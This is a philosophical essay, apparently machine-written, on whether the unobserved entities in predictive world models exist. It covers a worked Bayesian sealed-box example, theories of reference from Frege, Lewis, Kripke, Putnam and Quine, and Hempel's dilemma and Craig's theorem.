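# Symbol and Referent in World Models: Do the Things a Predictive Model Tracks Exist?

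## What is the difference between a symbol and the thing it stands for?

A world model is a structure used to predict observations, and it can be part of a person, a scientific theory or a machine. Many world models contain symbols for things that nobody observes directly. Chemists used atoms in their theories long before any instrument could detect a single one, and astronomers infer planets too faint to see from the wobble of the stars they circle. The symbols themselves certainly exist, as physical things such as ink marks or charges in a memory chip. Their existence does not settle whether the atoms and planets also exist, or whether a model's success in prediction is a good reason to think they do.

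In the debate about scientific realism, philosophers of science dispute whether a theory's success shows that the things it describes exist. Philosophers of language and mind come to a related question when they ask how one thing can be about another, as do cognitive scientists and computer scientists when they claim that an animal or a program "represents" something. All of them need a way to talk about a symbol without talking about the thing it stands for. Everyday speech offers little help because people use the same word for both.

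The idea that minds contain world models owes much to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out actions before choosing one. For Craik, prediction has three steps. The thinker translates an outside process into symbols, infers further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. Machines can do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, adds together oscillations of several frequencies so that the sum follows the height of the water at a given place. It works, despite looking nothing like the sea, because it shares what Craik called a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it behaves the same way in the respects that matter. He added that every model must break down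 somewhere, because its properties never match its target's completely. A person on the quay sees only one water level, not the separate oscillations, so even when the tide predictor works, we can still ask whether each pulley corresponds to anything in the sea.

### Carrier, content and referent

A symbol and the thing it stands for have different properties. The word "moon" has four letters but no craters. Logicians distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), a speaker who says that Jim went to Paris uses the name to talk about a man, and a speaker who says that "Jim" has three letters mentions the name to talk about a word. Quotation marks usually show that a word is being mentioned. One test is to swap in another expression for the same thing. A bachelor is an unmarried man, but it does not follow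 from "bachelor" having eight letters that "unmarried man" has eight. Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define mention, and some hold that a speaker can mention a word without quoting it, but the distinction is clear enough to use in simple cases.

The ink of the printed word "moon" is its carrier, the physical thing that does the representing, which philosophers usually call a "vehicle". In a brain, the carrier might be a single neuron or the activity of a population of neurons, two of the candidates that the philosopher Manolo Martínez (2025) lists in *Mental Representation*. A symbol is a carrier together with its role in a model. The symbol's content is what it means, or is supposed to be about, and its referent is the thing in the world that it stands for, if there is one.

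Many writers use "content" to include the thing itself. For Martínez, the content of the concept of Bad Bunny is the singer, and *What the hell is a representation anyway*, an essay on AI systems, treats the lines on a map as the vehicle and the territory as the content. This usage is harmless when the thing exists, but it is awkward for tree spirits, which Martínez gives as an example of something people have beliefs about even though it probably doesn't exist. He requires any theory of representation to allow for such cases, and distinguishing content from referent makes that possible.

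The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument for the separation. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name the planet Venus, so they share a referent. They present it differently, as a bright body seen before sunrise and as one seen after sunset, and a person can understand both phrases without knowing that they name the same planet. People had to learn this by studying the sky, because the phrases alone could not have revealed it. Frege called the way an expression presents a thing its sense, and the thing it names its reference. The term "content", as used here, includes sense in Frege's meaning.

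Confusing a symbol with the thing it stands for leads to mistakes in reasoning. In *The Quotation is Not the Referent* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Mary, who believes that the morning star is the god Lucifer and the evening star is the god Venus. John knows that both stars are the same planet. If he substitutes "evening star" for "morning star" inside Mary's beliefs, he will wrongly conclude that she believes the evening star is Lucifer. Yudkowsky compares this mistake to subtracting grams from metres. Mary's belief is a state of her brain that contains "morning star" rather than the planet itself, so John can't swap in "evening star" just because both terms refer to the same planet.

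Some expressions have content but no referent. Anyone who knows what a prime number is understands "the largest prime number", yet Euclid proved that there isn't one. His proof requires the phrase to have content, because a mathematician must understand what a largest prime would be to show that none exists.

A symbol therefore connects to its referent only indirectly. The linguist C. K. Ogden and the critic I. A. Richards argued this in 1923, in a passage that *Ogden & Richards's The Meaning of Meaning and Its Influence* reproduces. They drew a triangle with the symbol, the referent and somebody's thought at its corners, and held that the symbol connects with the referent only through the person who uses it. The name "Napoleon", for example, leads to a historian, then to a contemporary record, then to an eyewitness, and finally to the man. A similar chain could lead to a legend rather than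 a real person.

### Map and territory

A well-known experiment in child psychology shows when children learn to distinguish a belief from the thing it is about. A child watches Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When asked where Sally will look, children under about four name the box, where the marble is, while older children name the basket, where Sally thinks it is. *The Useful Idea of Truth*, also by Yudkowsky, uses this experiment to explain the comparison of beliefs to maps and of reality to the territory they depict. The older child has one symbol for Sally's belief, which is a pattern of activity in a brain, and another for the marble, which is a small plastic sphere.

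Yudkowsky then imagines a machine whose memory holds the statement that, with 98% probability, it is a cloudless day. Someone ships the machine to another continent, where its optical sensor registers the purple-black of night. The machine can overwrite the statement in its memory, but this changes neither the sky nor the sensor's next reading, so the statement and the sky have different causal powers.

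An old worry is that people only ever compare one belief with another, because they compare their beliefs with reality inside their own heads. Yudkowsky replies that a person's beliefs determine what they predict and reality determines what happens, and since predictions and outcomes sometimes differ, we need separate names for belief and reality. This reply works well for the sky, which the machine's sensor can register, but it is less decisive for things that no sensor registers. A mistaken belief about such a thing can show up only in a reading that the thing was supposed to explain, and a correct prediction of that reading does not show that the thing exists.

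### The sealed box

In a simple example, a sealed box has a lamp on its lid that either flashes or stays dark each second. To predict the lamp, an observer builds a model in which the box contains a switch with two positions, A and B. In the model, the lamp flashes with probability 0.9 when the switch is at A and 0.2 when it is at B. After each second, the switch changes position with probability 0.1. The lamp's behaviour is an observable, meaning a quantity the observer can read directly. The switch's position is a latent variable, which nobody ever observes and which the observer infers from observables.

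Suppose the observer starts with no idea where the switch is and gives each position a probability of 50%. The model then predicts a flash with probability 0.55, halfway between 0.9 and 0.2. The lamp flashes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the observer to weight each position by how strongly it had predicted what occurred:

P(A, given a flash) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

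This is the probability that the switch was at A during the second in which the lamp flashed. By the next second the switch may have moved. It is at A then if it was at A and stayed, or if it was at B and changed:

P(A, next second) = 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 ≈ 0.75

A prediction about the lamp follows, by averaging over the two positions:

P(another flash) = 0.755 × 0.9 + 0.245 × 0.2 ≈ 0.73

One flash has raised the predicted chance of a flash from 0.55 to 0.73. The observer repeats the same steps every second, each time starting from the latest probability for A. A few short records give the following values.

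| Record so far | Belief in A for the second just observed | Belief in A for the next second | Predicted chance of a flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| flash | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| dark | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| flash, flash | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| flash, dark | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The observer can throw the record away because, under the model, the current probability for A captures everything in it that is relevant to the next flash. A program that runs the model needs to store only that number.

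Researchers who build world models for robots and other machines use a larger version of the same scheme. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) concede that their field has no agreed definition of a world model. They start from an environment with a hidden state and an agent that receives partial observations, takes actions, and revises its belief about the state by Bayes' rule. The box is the simplest case, with two states and no actions. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) also starts from an unobserved state of the environment, and examines the conditions under which a trained model recovers it. That setting assumes the state exists, whereas the observer in front of the sealed box doesn't know whether it does, just as the chemists who first used atoms in their calculations didn't know whether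 atoms existed.

### Three questions about the switch

After the first flash, a memory register in the observer's computer holds the number 0.75. The register's physical state is the carrier. The carrier's content is that the switch is at A, held with 75% confidence. The referent, if there is one, is a switch inside the box. We can ask whether the carrier exists, what its content is, and whether it has a referent.

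The carrier is easy to find in a computer, because an engineer can locate the register and measure the charges in it. It is harder to find in a brain. Mace points out in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that an experimenter who intervenes on a brain changes several things at once, and so may be unable to tell which of many candidate structures carries a given memory. This uncertainty is no reason to doubt that the candidates are physical. However, a physical state is not a carrier merely because someone can learn from it. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but Martínez observes that nothing in the tree reads them. On some theories, the rings therefore represent nothing to the tree.

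What the carrier is about does not follow from its physical make-up. The same charges in another program could encode a 75% chance of rain. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the point with an adding machine, which takes two mappings to describe. One sorts the machine's physical states into numerals. The other assigns numbers to the numerals, so that when the machine is in the states for 2 and 3 it goes on to the state for 5. An engineer could trace every cause and effect inside the machine and still lack the second mapping. (What makes one assignment of contents the right one is itself in dispute.)

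Suppose everyone agrees that the number in the register is about a switch, and then somebody opens the box. It may contain a switch that flips about once in ten seconds, or a roll of punched paper tape whose holes happen to produce flashes with the same statistics. The register holds 0.75 in either case, with the same content and the same forecast, but the symbol has a referent only in the first case. An observer can therefore be wrong in two ways. The switch may exist but be at B, much as a scrub jay may be wrong about where its food is, or there may be no switch, in which case the belief resembles a belief in tree spirits. An observer outside the box may be unable to distinguish these errors.

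Pointing at the register therefore proves only that the symbol for the switch exists. Someone who says "of course the switch exists, it is stored right here" has slipped from mentioning the symbol to using it. Calling the switch "only a number in the program" is the opposite mistake. It draws a conclusion about the inside of the box from a description of the carrier, though a number in the observer's computer could never light the lamp. Craik avoided a similar mistake about arithmetic. He suggested that the great usefulness of numbers may show how flexible our neural machinery is without proving that numbers have a "real existence".

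Some philosophers doubt that reference is so central. In the preprint *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, Renne Pesonen argues that something is a representation because it is useful for drawing inferences, whether or not it is true or refers to anything. Scientists do learn from models of hypothetical systems and from idealised models that are literally false. If Pesonen is right, one can explain what the number in the register does for its user without mentioning a real switch. But someone deciding whether to open the box to look for a switch to repair still wants to know whether there is one.

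The box model may well have predictive success, meaning it assigns high probability to the observations that then occur, especially ones it was not built to fit. Scientific realism is the view that this kind of success in our best theories is good reason to believe in the unobserved things they describe. A realist about the box would therefore expect to find a switch. Instrumentalism is a family of views that treat a theory as a tool for prediction and withhold belief in its unobserved things. An instrumentalist would rely on the forecasts without deciding whether the switch exists. Fictionalism is the view that talk of certain things is useful and may continue without belief that they exist. A fictionalist would keep saying "the switch is probably at A" the way readers say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street.

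## What makes a symbol stand for one thing rather than another?

The realist and the instrumentalist disagree about whether to believe in the switch, but both assume they know what would count as finding it. Suppose somebody opens the box and finds a lever with three positions. Whether that lever is the switch in the observer's model depends on what connects a symbol to its referent. Philosophers have proposed four main answers. A symbol may refer to whatever fits the theory's description, whatever the symbol's history traces back to, whatever shares the model's structure, or whatever the symbol has the function of tracking.

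Two terms from the history of science are good tests for a theory of reference, which should give Niels Bohr's "electron" a referent and "phlogiston" none. In 1913 Bohr pictured electrons circling the atomic nucleus in definite orbits. Physicists have since given up the orbits, but they still say that Bohr was talking about electrons and had false beliefs about them. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance they called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning bodies instead take up oxygen from the air, and chemists now say that phlogiston does not exist.

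### Description

The American philosopher David Lewis worked out the descriptive answer in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). His method starts by joining all of a theory's claims into one long sentence. Some words in the sentence are new with the theory, and the rest are old words that people understood beforehand. The old words need not describe anything observable. "Inside" is an old word, and people understand it perfectly well when they talk about the contents of a sealed box. Lewis then replaces each new word with a variable. In the box model the new words are "switch", "A" and "B", and the result is a formula:

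Let T(x, y, z) mean that x is inside the box and has two positions, y and z; that the lamp flashes with probability 0.9 when x is at y and 0.2 when x is at z; and that x changes position with probability 0.1 after each second.

Any trio of things that satisfies the formula "realizes" the theory. The theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is the claim that at least one such trio exists. It contains none of the new words, but it implies every sentence in the old vocabulary that the original theory implies.

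Lewis defines "switch" as the name of the first member of the only trio that realizes the theory, and "A" and "B" as the names of the other two, so all three words gain their referents together. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) gives the example of a detective who blames a series of murders on a couple and calls them Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher. If exactly one couple did what the detective describes, both names gain referents at the same time.

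Nothing in the world matches what the phlogiston theory describes, so "phlogiston" names nothing, which is the right result. "Phlogiston" still has meaning, as "Santa Claus" does, because the theory specifies what the word would name if the theory were true.

Taken strictly, though, the method makes reference fail too easily. If the real probability of a flash at A is 0.88 rather than 0.9, nothing in the box realizes the theory and "switch" names nothing, even though anyone who opened the box would see a switch. Bohr's "electron" would lose its referent in the same way. Lewis notes that a stronger theory runs a greater risk of having no realization, so the more an observer claims about the switch, the more likely it is that the word names nothing. His remedy is to let a term refer to whatever comes nearest to realizing the theory, if it comes near enough, but he gives no rule for how near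 is enough. This leaves some cases unclear. A punched tape that imitates the switch's flashes will have stretches where the holes are dense and stretches where they are sparse, and a generous judge might count those as two positions and the tape as a switch of sorts.

A theory can also fit too many things. Suppose the box contains two levers that always move together, and either fits the description. In 1970 Lewis held that a term with several equally good candidates names nothing, because scientists can reasonably hope for a theory that only one set of things realizes. By 1984 he allowed such a term to refer equally to each candidate. He cited the philosopher Hartry Field's example of Newton's "mass", which corresponds to more than one quantity in later physics.

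### Causal history

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to a thing even when its users describe the thing badly. For Kripke, somebody gives a thing its name, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who knows only that Feynman was some physicist still refers to Feynman, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that began with him. Putnam extended the idea to kinds of stuff. In *Meaning and reference* (1973), he imagined pairs of people in exactly the same psychological state whose words have different referents. His best-known case is Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts about "water", but each was talking about the liquid on their own planet.

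This account works well for electrons. If physicists used "electron" for whatever produced certain effects in their instruments, Bohr was referring to electrons no matter how badly he described their motion. Similarly, the observer's symbol can still refer to the switch when the observer's probabilities are slightly wrong.

Reference now succeeds too easily. If "switch" refers to whatever makes the lamp flash as it does, then in the other box it refers to the punched tape, and the observer cannot be wrong about the switch's existence. By the same reasoning, chemists introduced "phlogiston" for whatever was responsible for burning, and oxygen is responsible for burning, so the word referred to oxygen all along. The chemists' only mistake would be thinking that it left the burning body when in fact it was going in. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. Every event also has many causes. A flash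 depends on the switch, but also on the battery, the filament and the person who built the box, and causal history alone does not determine which of them "switch" refers to.

A causal theorist can answer both objections by adding that the cause must be roughly the kind of thing that speakers took it to be, but then reference depends partly on description again. Lewis preferred to put the causal claims into the description itself, so that "beech" would refer to the trees that are the source, in a certain way, of our use of the word. A mixture of this kind handles both test cases sensibly. Electrons caused the effects and fit many of the claims, while oxygen caused the burning but fits few of the claims about phlogiston. Pesonen objects to theories that combine a causal factor with a descriptive or inferential one. If the two factors always pick out the same thing, one of them is redundant,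 and if they don't, the theory needs a further principle to decide between them. Lewis could reply that a word refers to whatever fits best overall, although nobody has said exactly how to measure fit.

### Structure and function

Craik's tide predictor suggests another answer, that a model stands for whatever shares its structure. But one structure can fit many different things. The box model is an equally good fit for a friend who carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, in a town where the weather changes on one day in ten. Scientists take advantage of such coincidences. Pesonen mentions the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnetism and social scientists later used to study opinion formation, among other things. Its equations alone do not determine whether it concerns magnets or voters. Structure may help to match a model's parts with the parts of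 a target, but something else has to determine what the target is. (The mathematician Max Newman raised a more extreme version of this objection in 1928.) This answer also makes error hard to explain, because a mistaken model does not share its target's structure.

The functional answer, called teleosemantics, owes most to the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, and a diseased heart keeps that function even when it stops pumping. In the same way, a state of an animal's brain may have the function of corresponding to food even when it fails to do so. A purely causal theory cannot account for this kind of failure. If a brain state stands for whatever reliably triggers it, and a cow at dusk reliably triggers the "horse" state, then that state stands for both horses and cows at dusk.

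However, a brain state's function doesn't settle what it stands for, even in simple creatures. When a frog snaps at a small, dark, moving thing, its brain state might stand for flies, for food, or for small, dark, moving things. These nearly always coincide in a pond, so the same snaps would have fed the frog's ancestors whichever of them the state stood for. Pesonen considers the problem unsolved after decades of work.

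Theoretical terms are harder still, because our ancestors didn't survive by tracking electrons. The functions of these terms would have to come from learning, or from whatever made people keep using the words. Imagine a program that learns the box model by adjusting its numbers whenever it predicts the lamp badly. Only flashes affect the adjustments, so a program trained on the punched tape ends up with the same numbers as one trained on the switch. We could say that the number in its register has the function of tracking a switch, or only of tracking whatever helps to predict the lamp, and the training doesn't favour either description. The same difficulty arises for language models. Phlogiston is a problem here too, because a functional theory may also make oxygen the referent. The word helped chemists to group burning with rusting and breathing, and it was useful partly because oxygen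 plays a role in all three.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam argued that even if the observer's theory were complete and every prediction came true, its words would not have to refer to the right things.

An example world contains only a lamp, a switch and a battery. An interpretation of the observer's language assigns each name an object and each predicate the objects it is true of. The table gives the ordinary interpretation and two deviant ones.

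| Expression | Ordinary | All three objects moved | Only the hidden objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the lamp" | the lamp | the switch | the lamp |
| "the switch" | the switch | the battery | the battery |
| "the battery" | the battery | the lamp | the switch |
| "flashes" | true of the lamp | true of the switch | true of the lamp |
| "has two positions" | true of the switch | true of the battery | true of the battery |
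| "controls" | true of the switch and the lamp, in that order | true of the battery and the switch, in that order | true of the battery and the lamp, in that order |

The middle deviant column comes from a permutation, a rule that sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out. Here the rule sends the lamp to the switch, the switch to the battery and the battery to the lamp. Each name now refers to the object that the rule assigns to its old referent, and each predicate now applies to the objects that the rule assigns to the ones it applied to before.

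"The switch controls the lamp" is true on the ordinary interpretation. It remains true under a new interpretation on which "the switch" refers to the battery, "the lamp" refers to the switch, and "controls" expresses a relation that the battery bears to the switch. "The battery has two positions" is false on the ordinary interpretation. It remains false under the new one, because "the battery" now refers to the lamp and "has two positions" is true only of the battery.

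The same holds for every sentence. If p is the permutation, a and b are the ordinary referents of two names, and R is the set of pairs of which a predicate is ordinarily true, then the reinterpreted predicate is true of (p(a), p(b)) exactly when (a, b) is in R. Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values. So do sentences built from them with "and", "or" and "not", because their truth values depend only on those of the simple sentences. Sentences with "something" or "everything" also keep theirs, because the permutation covers the whole world. If an object x made "something controls the lamp" true before, p(x) makes it true now. Three objects have six permutations, including the one that changes nothing, and ten objects have 3,628,800. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* works through a world of five objects in which the cat's name "Nana" and the word "electron" change referents while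 every sentence keeps its truth value.

The last column of the table swaps only the switch and the battery. "The lamp" still refers to the lamp and "flashes" is still true of it, so every report of an observation keeps its ordinary meaning. This avoids the objection that "the lamp" can't refer to a hidden switch when the observer can see the lamp flashing. In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam likewise required words for observable things to apply to them correctly and let the interpretation vary elsewhere. He argued that appealing to observations people could have made but did not doesn't help, because claims about what would have happened are more sentences that need an interpretation. So no number of correct predictions about the lamp will show that "switch" refers to the switch and not to the battery.

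So far we have assumed a true theory and shown that its words could have other referents. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, drew the stronger conclusion that an ideal theory, one that is consistent, simple and elegant and fits every observation, could not be false. By a theorem of logic, any consistent theory has a model in the logician's sense, a collection of objects about which all its sentences are true. If we choose a model with as many objects as the world has pieces, we can pair the objects with the pieces one to one. We can then let each word apply to a piece whenever it applies to that piece's partner in the model, which makes the theory true of the world.

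As Lewis remarks, the argument needs little mathematics and works for almost any consistent theory and almost any world with enough things in it. In the box with the punched tape, we could let "the switch" refer to the tape and reinterpret "has two positions" and the other words to make the observer's theory true. If such an interpretation is as good as any other, an ideal theory cannot be false. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory might be false. Lewis found this incredible and treated the argument as a paradox containing a mistake to be found.

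Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* already contained one reply, in its discussion of John Winnie's proof that no theory has a unique realization. Winnie allowed old words to change their meaning when applied to unobserved things, but Lewis did not. "Has two positions" was true of light switches and railway points before anyone built the box, is not true of batteries, and means the same when the lid is closed. Keeping the old meanings fixed blocks the swap in the last column, as long as the old words have definite referents. But Putnam's argument applies to the whole language at once, and a theory that defines new words by old ones cannot explain how the first words got their referents.

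### Gavagai

The American philosopher W. V. Quine had raised a related doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language who hears a local speaker exclaim "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life are present too, and anyone who points at the rabbit points at all three. The linguist might point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate the local words for "the same as". Those words might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", since a change in the translation of one word can always make up for a change in another.

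According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine agreed that a practical linguist will choose "rabbit", but he denied that the choice has any objective basis. He held that the only facts about meaning are facts about how people are disposed to speak, and those dispositions fit all the translations. Philosophers call this the inscrutability of reference, and Quine applied it to our own language as well as foreign ones.

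Causal contact helps less here than it did against the swapped battery. Light from the rabbit is also light from a part of it, so the candidate referents share nearly all of their effects on the speaker. But Quine's alternatives cast little doubt on what exists. An undetached part of a switch exists only where a switch does, so someone asking whether the box holds a switch or a tape would get the same answer on any of Quine's translations.

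### What could rule out the deviant interpretations?

The simplest reply to Putnam is that causes rule out the unintended interpretations. The switch, not the battery, makes the lamp's behaviour vary in the way that led the observer to use the word. Putnam expected this reply, and wrote that how "causes" refers is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" does. An interpretation that swaps the switch and the battery can also change what "causes" refers to, so that "the switch causes the changes" is still true when "the switch" refers to the battery. If the observer adds a causal theory of reference to the rest of the theory, Putnam has more sentences to reinterpret, but they are no harder to reinterpret.

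Lewis answered that Putnam had confused a condition on reference with a theory about that condition. Causal theorists require that the thing actually cause the use of the word, not that the sentence "words refer to their causes" come out true on some interpretation. The mercury in a thermometer rises because the room is warm, whatever anybody means by "because", and causal theorists think words are tied to things in an equally real way.

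This does not win the argument, as Lewis admitted. Whenever a causal theorist explains how words refer, an opponent can ask what the words in the explanation refer to, and can repeat the question after every answer. The explanation may still be correct, and its own words may refer for the reason it gives. Lewis also found Putnam inconsistent for exempting from his argument people who believe that the mind grasps its objects by a supernatural power. Lewis could not see why grasping a cat with a mysterious faculty should secure reference better than holding her in one's hands.

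As PhilPapers notes, much of the later debate concerns whether Putnam's retort is legitimate. Some of his defenders think he was only demanding a substantive and plausible account of causation, which they doubt anyone can supply. Lewis's distinction still seems right. Putnam did show that sentences do not determine their own referents, however many there are and however well they predict. Jody Azzouni similarly finds that a set of sentences with fixed truth values can do little by itself to fix reference. These results leave open whether something other than sentences can fix it.

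Lewis preferred to put causal claims into the description, so he needed another condition, and he looked for it in the referents. Most of the classes we can form are arbitrary. His example of an arbitrary object consists of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Other classes group things that are objectively alike, such as everything made of silver. Lewis proposed that such natural classes and properties are more eligible as referents, and that the correct interpretation best balances making the theory true with using eligible referents.

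The deviant interpretation of the box does badly by this standard. If "has two positions" is true of this battery and false of this switch, but true of light switches and railway points everywhere else, the phrase picks out an arbitrary class. Sometimes the arbitrariness is less obvious. In PhilPapers' example, a permutation makes "cat" apply to cherries, and cherries are about as natural a class as cats. But "heavier than" would then have to hold between cherries whenever the corresponding cats differ in weight, and that relation is arbitrary. Once such interpretations are ruled out, a theory can again be false, and so can the observer's belief that the box contains a switch when it holds only tape.

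Lewis held that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and puddles are less natural because defining them in physical terms takes a long chain of definitions. Arbitrary classes take far longer chains, so they are less natural still. Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover exactly such properties. His solution presupposes that the world contains objective similarities, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that. It also does not resolve Quine's example, since Lewis conceded that rabbit parts and rabbit stages are scarcely less eligible as referents than rabbits.

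Even if Putnam were entirely right, the box would still contain a switch and a battery, and the problem would be saying which of them "switch" stands for. Traditional anti-realists doubt that there is a world independent of our minds, or that our words can refer to it. Putnam's argument, as Lewis observes, by contrast gives each word too many referents.

### Is aboutness a basic relation?

Some philosophers suspect that all of these theories try to explain something that doesn't exist. Putnam argued that only magic could connect a word to its object if the connection depended on nothing outside the speaker's head. *External Reference and Residual Magic* applies this criticism to Putnam's own theory, arguing that his causal chains still assume a real relation of reference between words and things, and that we should give up this assumption too.

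Pragmatic inferentialism is deflationary in the same way. This is Pesonen's name for the view that a representation is whatever helps its user draw inferences. At a dinner table, a salt shaker, a pepper mill and a mug can show the relative positions of three Lithuanian cities. The pepper mill represents Kaunas because the people at the table have agreed that it does, and Pesonen thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it *really* does. Such representation is easy to set up but often useless, since studying the mill reveals nothing new about Kaunas. Nobody makes agreements about the models in their own head. Interaction with the environment takes the place of agreement, as a person acts, sees what happens, and builds a model of the situation that guides further action.

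James Clerk Maxwell used drawings of vortices and idle wheels to work out his theory of electromagnetism. A believer in reference will ask what made these false models concern the same thing as the later theory. Pesonen answers that it does not matter whether the models referred to anything in particular, as long as scientists could use each to inform and constrain the others. This answer overlooks that a physicist who corrects one model using another must already take both to concern the same thing, and that the correction would be a mistake if they did not. Pesonen also concedes that it would be surprising if a model supported correct and non-trivial inferences without capturing something important about its target, such as its causal structure, and a realist needs little more than that to start arguing for the switch.

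Steven Byrnes, who writes about the algorithms of the brain, defended a similar position in an exchange with a reader. Suppose a machine affects the light that reaches a person's eyes, and a learning algorithm in the brain builds a model to predict what the eyes will register. Part of the model will often come to resemble the machine, because the resemblance usually improves prediction. Byrnes thinks this causal story leaves no deeper fact about reference to explain. A good map of London clearly represents the city because it matches the city in many ways, a mapmaker intended the match, and people use it to find their way. If an identical map came about by chance, he thinks arguing over whether it really represents London would be as pointless as arguing over whether a virus is really alive.

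The reader objected that borderline cases were not the problem, and gave a modern version of Frege's example of the two names for Venus. A blogger wrote first as Yvain and later as Scott. Somebody who doesn't know this can think about Yvain on Monday and Scott on Tuesday. If thinking about a person were simply a relation between the thinker and that person, these would be the same thought. Byrnes replied that the brain contains two entries for one man, much as an online map might list the same restaurant under "KFC" and "Kentucky Fried Chicken". That explains why the thoughts differ, but the reader also wanted to know what makes both entries stand for one man.

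Empty names make the difficulty worse. Even if God does not exist, thinking about God is different from thinking about the largest prime number. If thinking were a relation to a referent, the two would be the same, since both would be relations to nothing. The difference must therefore lie in their content. The question is then what gives an entry in the brain its content, and what connects that content to a referent when there is one.

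Resemblance cannot fully explain what a symbol stands for. One reader raised the case of someone who wonders what is in a closed suitcase that holds a sock. The thought is about the sock, though nothing in the thinker's mind resembles one. Byrnes replied that the thinker does know a few things about the object, such as where it is and roughly how big it can be, and that a latent variable in a learned model can carry this partial knowledge. But this is reference by description. "The thing in the suitcase" picks out the sock because the thinker already has symbols for the suitcase and for being inside something. Byrnes's causal account therefore draws on the theories of reference that it was meant to make unnecessary. However, the reader did not show that description, causes and learning must rest on some further relation of aboutness.

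A deflationist can also ask about the switch without using the word "refer", by asking whether something inside the box has two positions and affects the lamp in the way the model describes. The claim that there is such a thing is the Ramsey sentence of the box model. As long as its old words keep their ordinary meanings, the sentence is true if the box holds such a switch and false if it holds a roll of tape. So someone who gives up all talk of reference can still be right or wrong about what is in the box.

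## Could a model predict as well without its unobserved things?

The Ramsey sentence of the box model omits the word "switch", but it is still a claim that something inside the box has two positions. An instrumentalist may want to drop that claim too and keep only the forecasts about the lamp. If that is possible, the switch seems optional, and perhaps atoms and electrons do too.

### The theoretician's dilemma

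*The Theoretician's Dilemma* (Hempel, 1958) gave this question its standard form. Hempel starts from the rough generalisation that wood floats on water and iron sinks in it, but some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron sphere can float. A better law says that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. To use the law, we weigh the solid and the liquid, measure their volumes, and compare the specific gravities we calculate. For the sake of the example, Hempel treats specific gravity as something nobody observes directly. But it is weight divided by volume, so we can restate the law in terms of weights and volumes and make the same predictions without it.

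Some psychologists wanted to treat the mind in the same way. Clark Hull asked why anyone should use several equations where one would do. B. F. Skinner argued that if a stimulus determines an inner state, and the inner state determines a response, then some law must connect the stimulus to the response. A psychologist could look for that law and ignore the inner state.

Hempel turned these thoughts into a dilemma. If a theory's theoretical terms serve their purpose, they connect observations with other observations. A law that connects the observations directly could then replace them, so the theory doesn't need them. If they don't serve their purpose, it doesn't need them either.

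The argument's weak point is its claim that a direct law can always replace theoretical terms that work. Specific gravity was an easy case because it can be defined using observables, but most theoretical terms can't be. For example, a mercury thermometer measures temperature only between mercury's freezing and boiling points, so "temperature" cannot simply mean the thermometer's reading. The American logician William Craig found a way to replace theoretical terms without defining them.

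### Craig's theorem

Craig's theorem applies to any theory whose axioms and rules of proof a computer could check, and whose vocabulary is divided into observational and theoretical words. For any such theory, there is a second theory that uses only the observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences. A computer could also check the second theory's axioms.

*What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?* (Matos, 2014) reproduces Putnam's version of the proof. A computer goes through every possible proof in the original theory, from the shortest upwards, and writes down what each one proves. The list never ends, but every consequence of the theory eventually appears on it. The computer strikes out each sentence that contains a theoretical word, which leaves a list of all the observational consequences.

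If this list were the new set of axioms, nobody could always tell whether a given sentence was an axiom. If the sentence isn't among the first million entries, it might be further on, and a computer that kept looking might never be able to answer "no". Craig instead wrote the first sentence on the list once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on. If the third sentence is "ice floats on water", the third axiom is "ice floats on water and ice floats on water and ice floats on water". The repetition doesn't change what the sentence means, but the number of copies gives its position on the list. To check a supposed axiom, the computer counts the copies, runs the list to that position and compares the entry there with the repeated sentence.

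The resulting theory has infinitely many axioms, even if the original had three, because every observational consequence gets its own axiom. Craig said that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". He also proved that, for some theories, no finite set of observational axioms would be enough. The theoretical words are gone from the axioms, but they remain in the procedure for recognising an axiom, since the computer has to go through the original theory's proofs. For this reason Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, calls the new theory parasitic on the old one.

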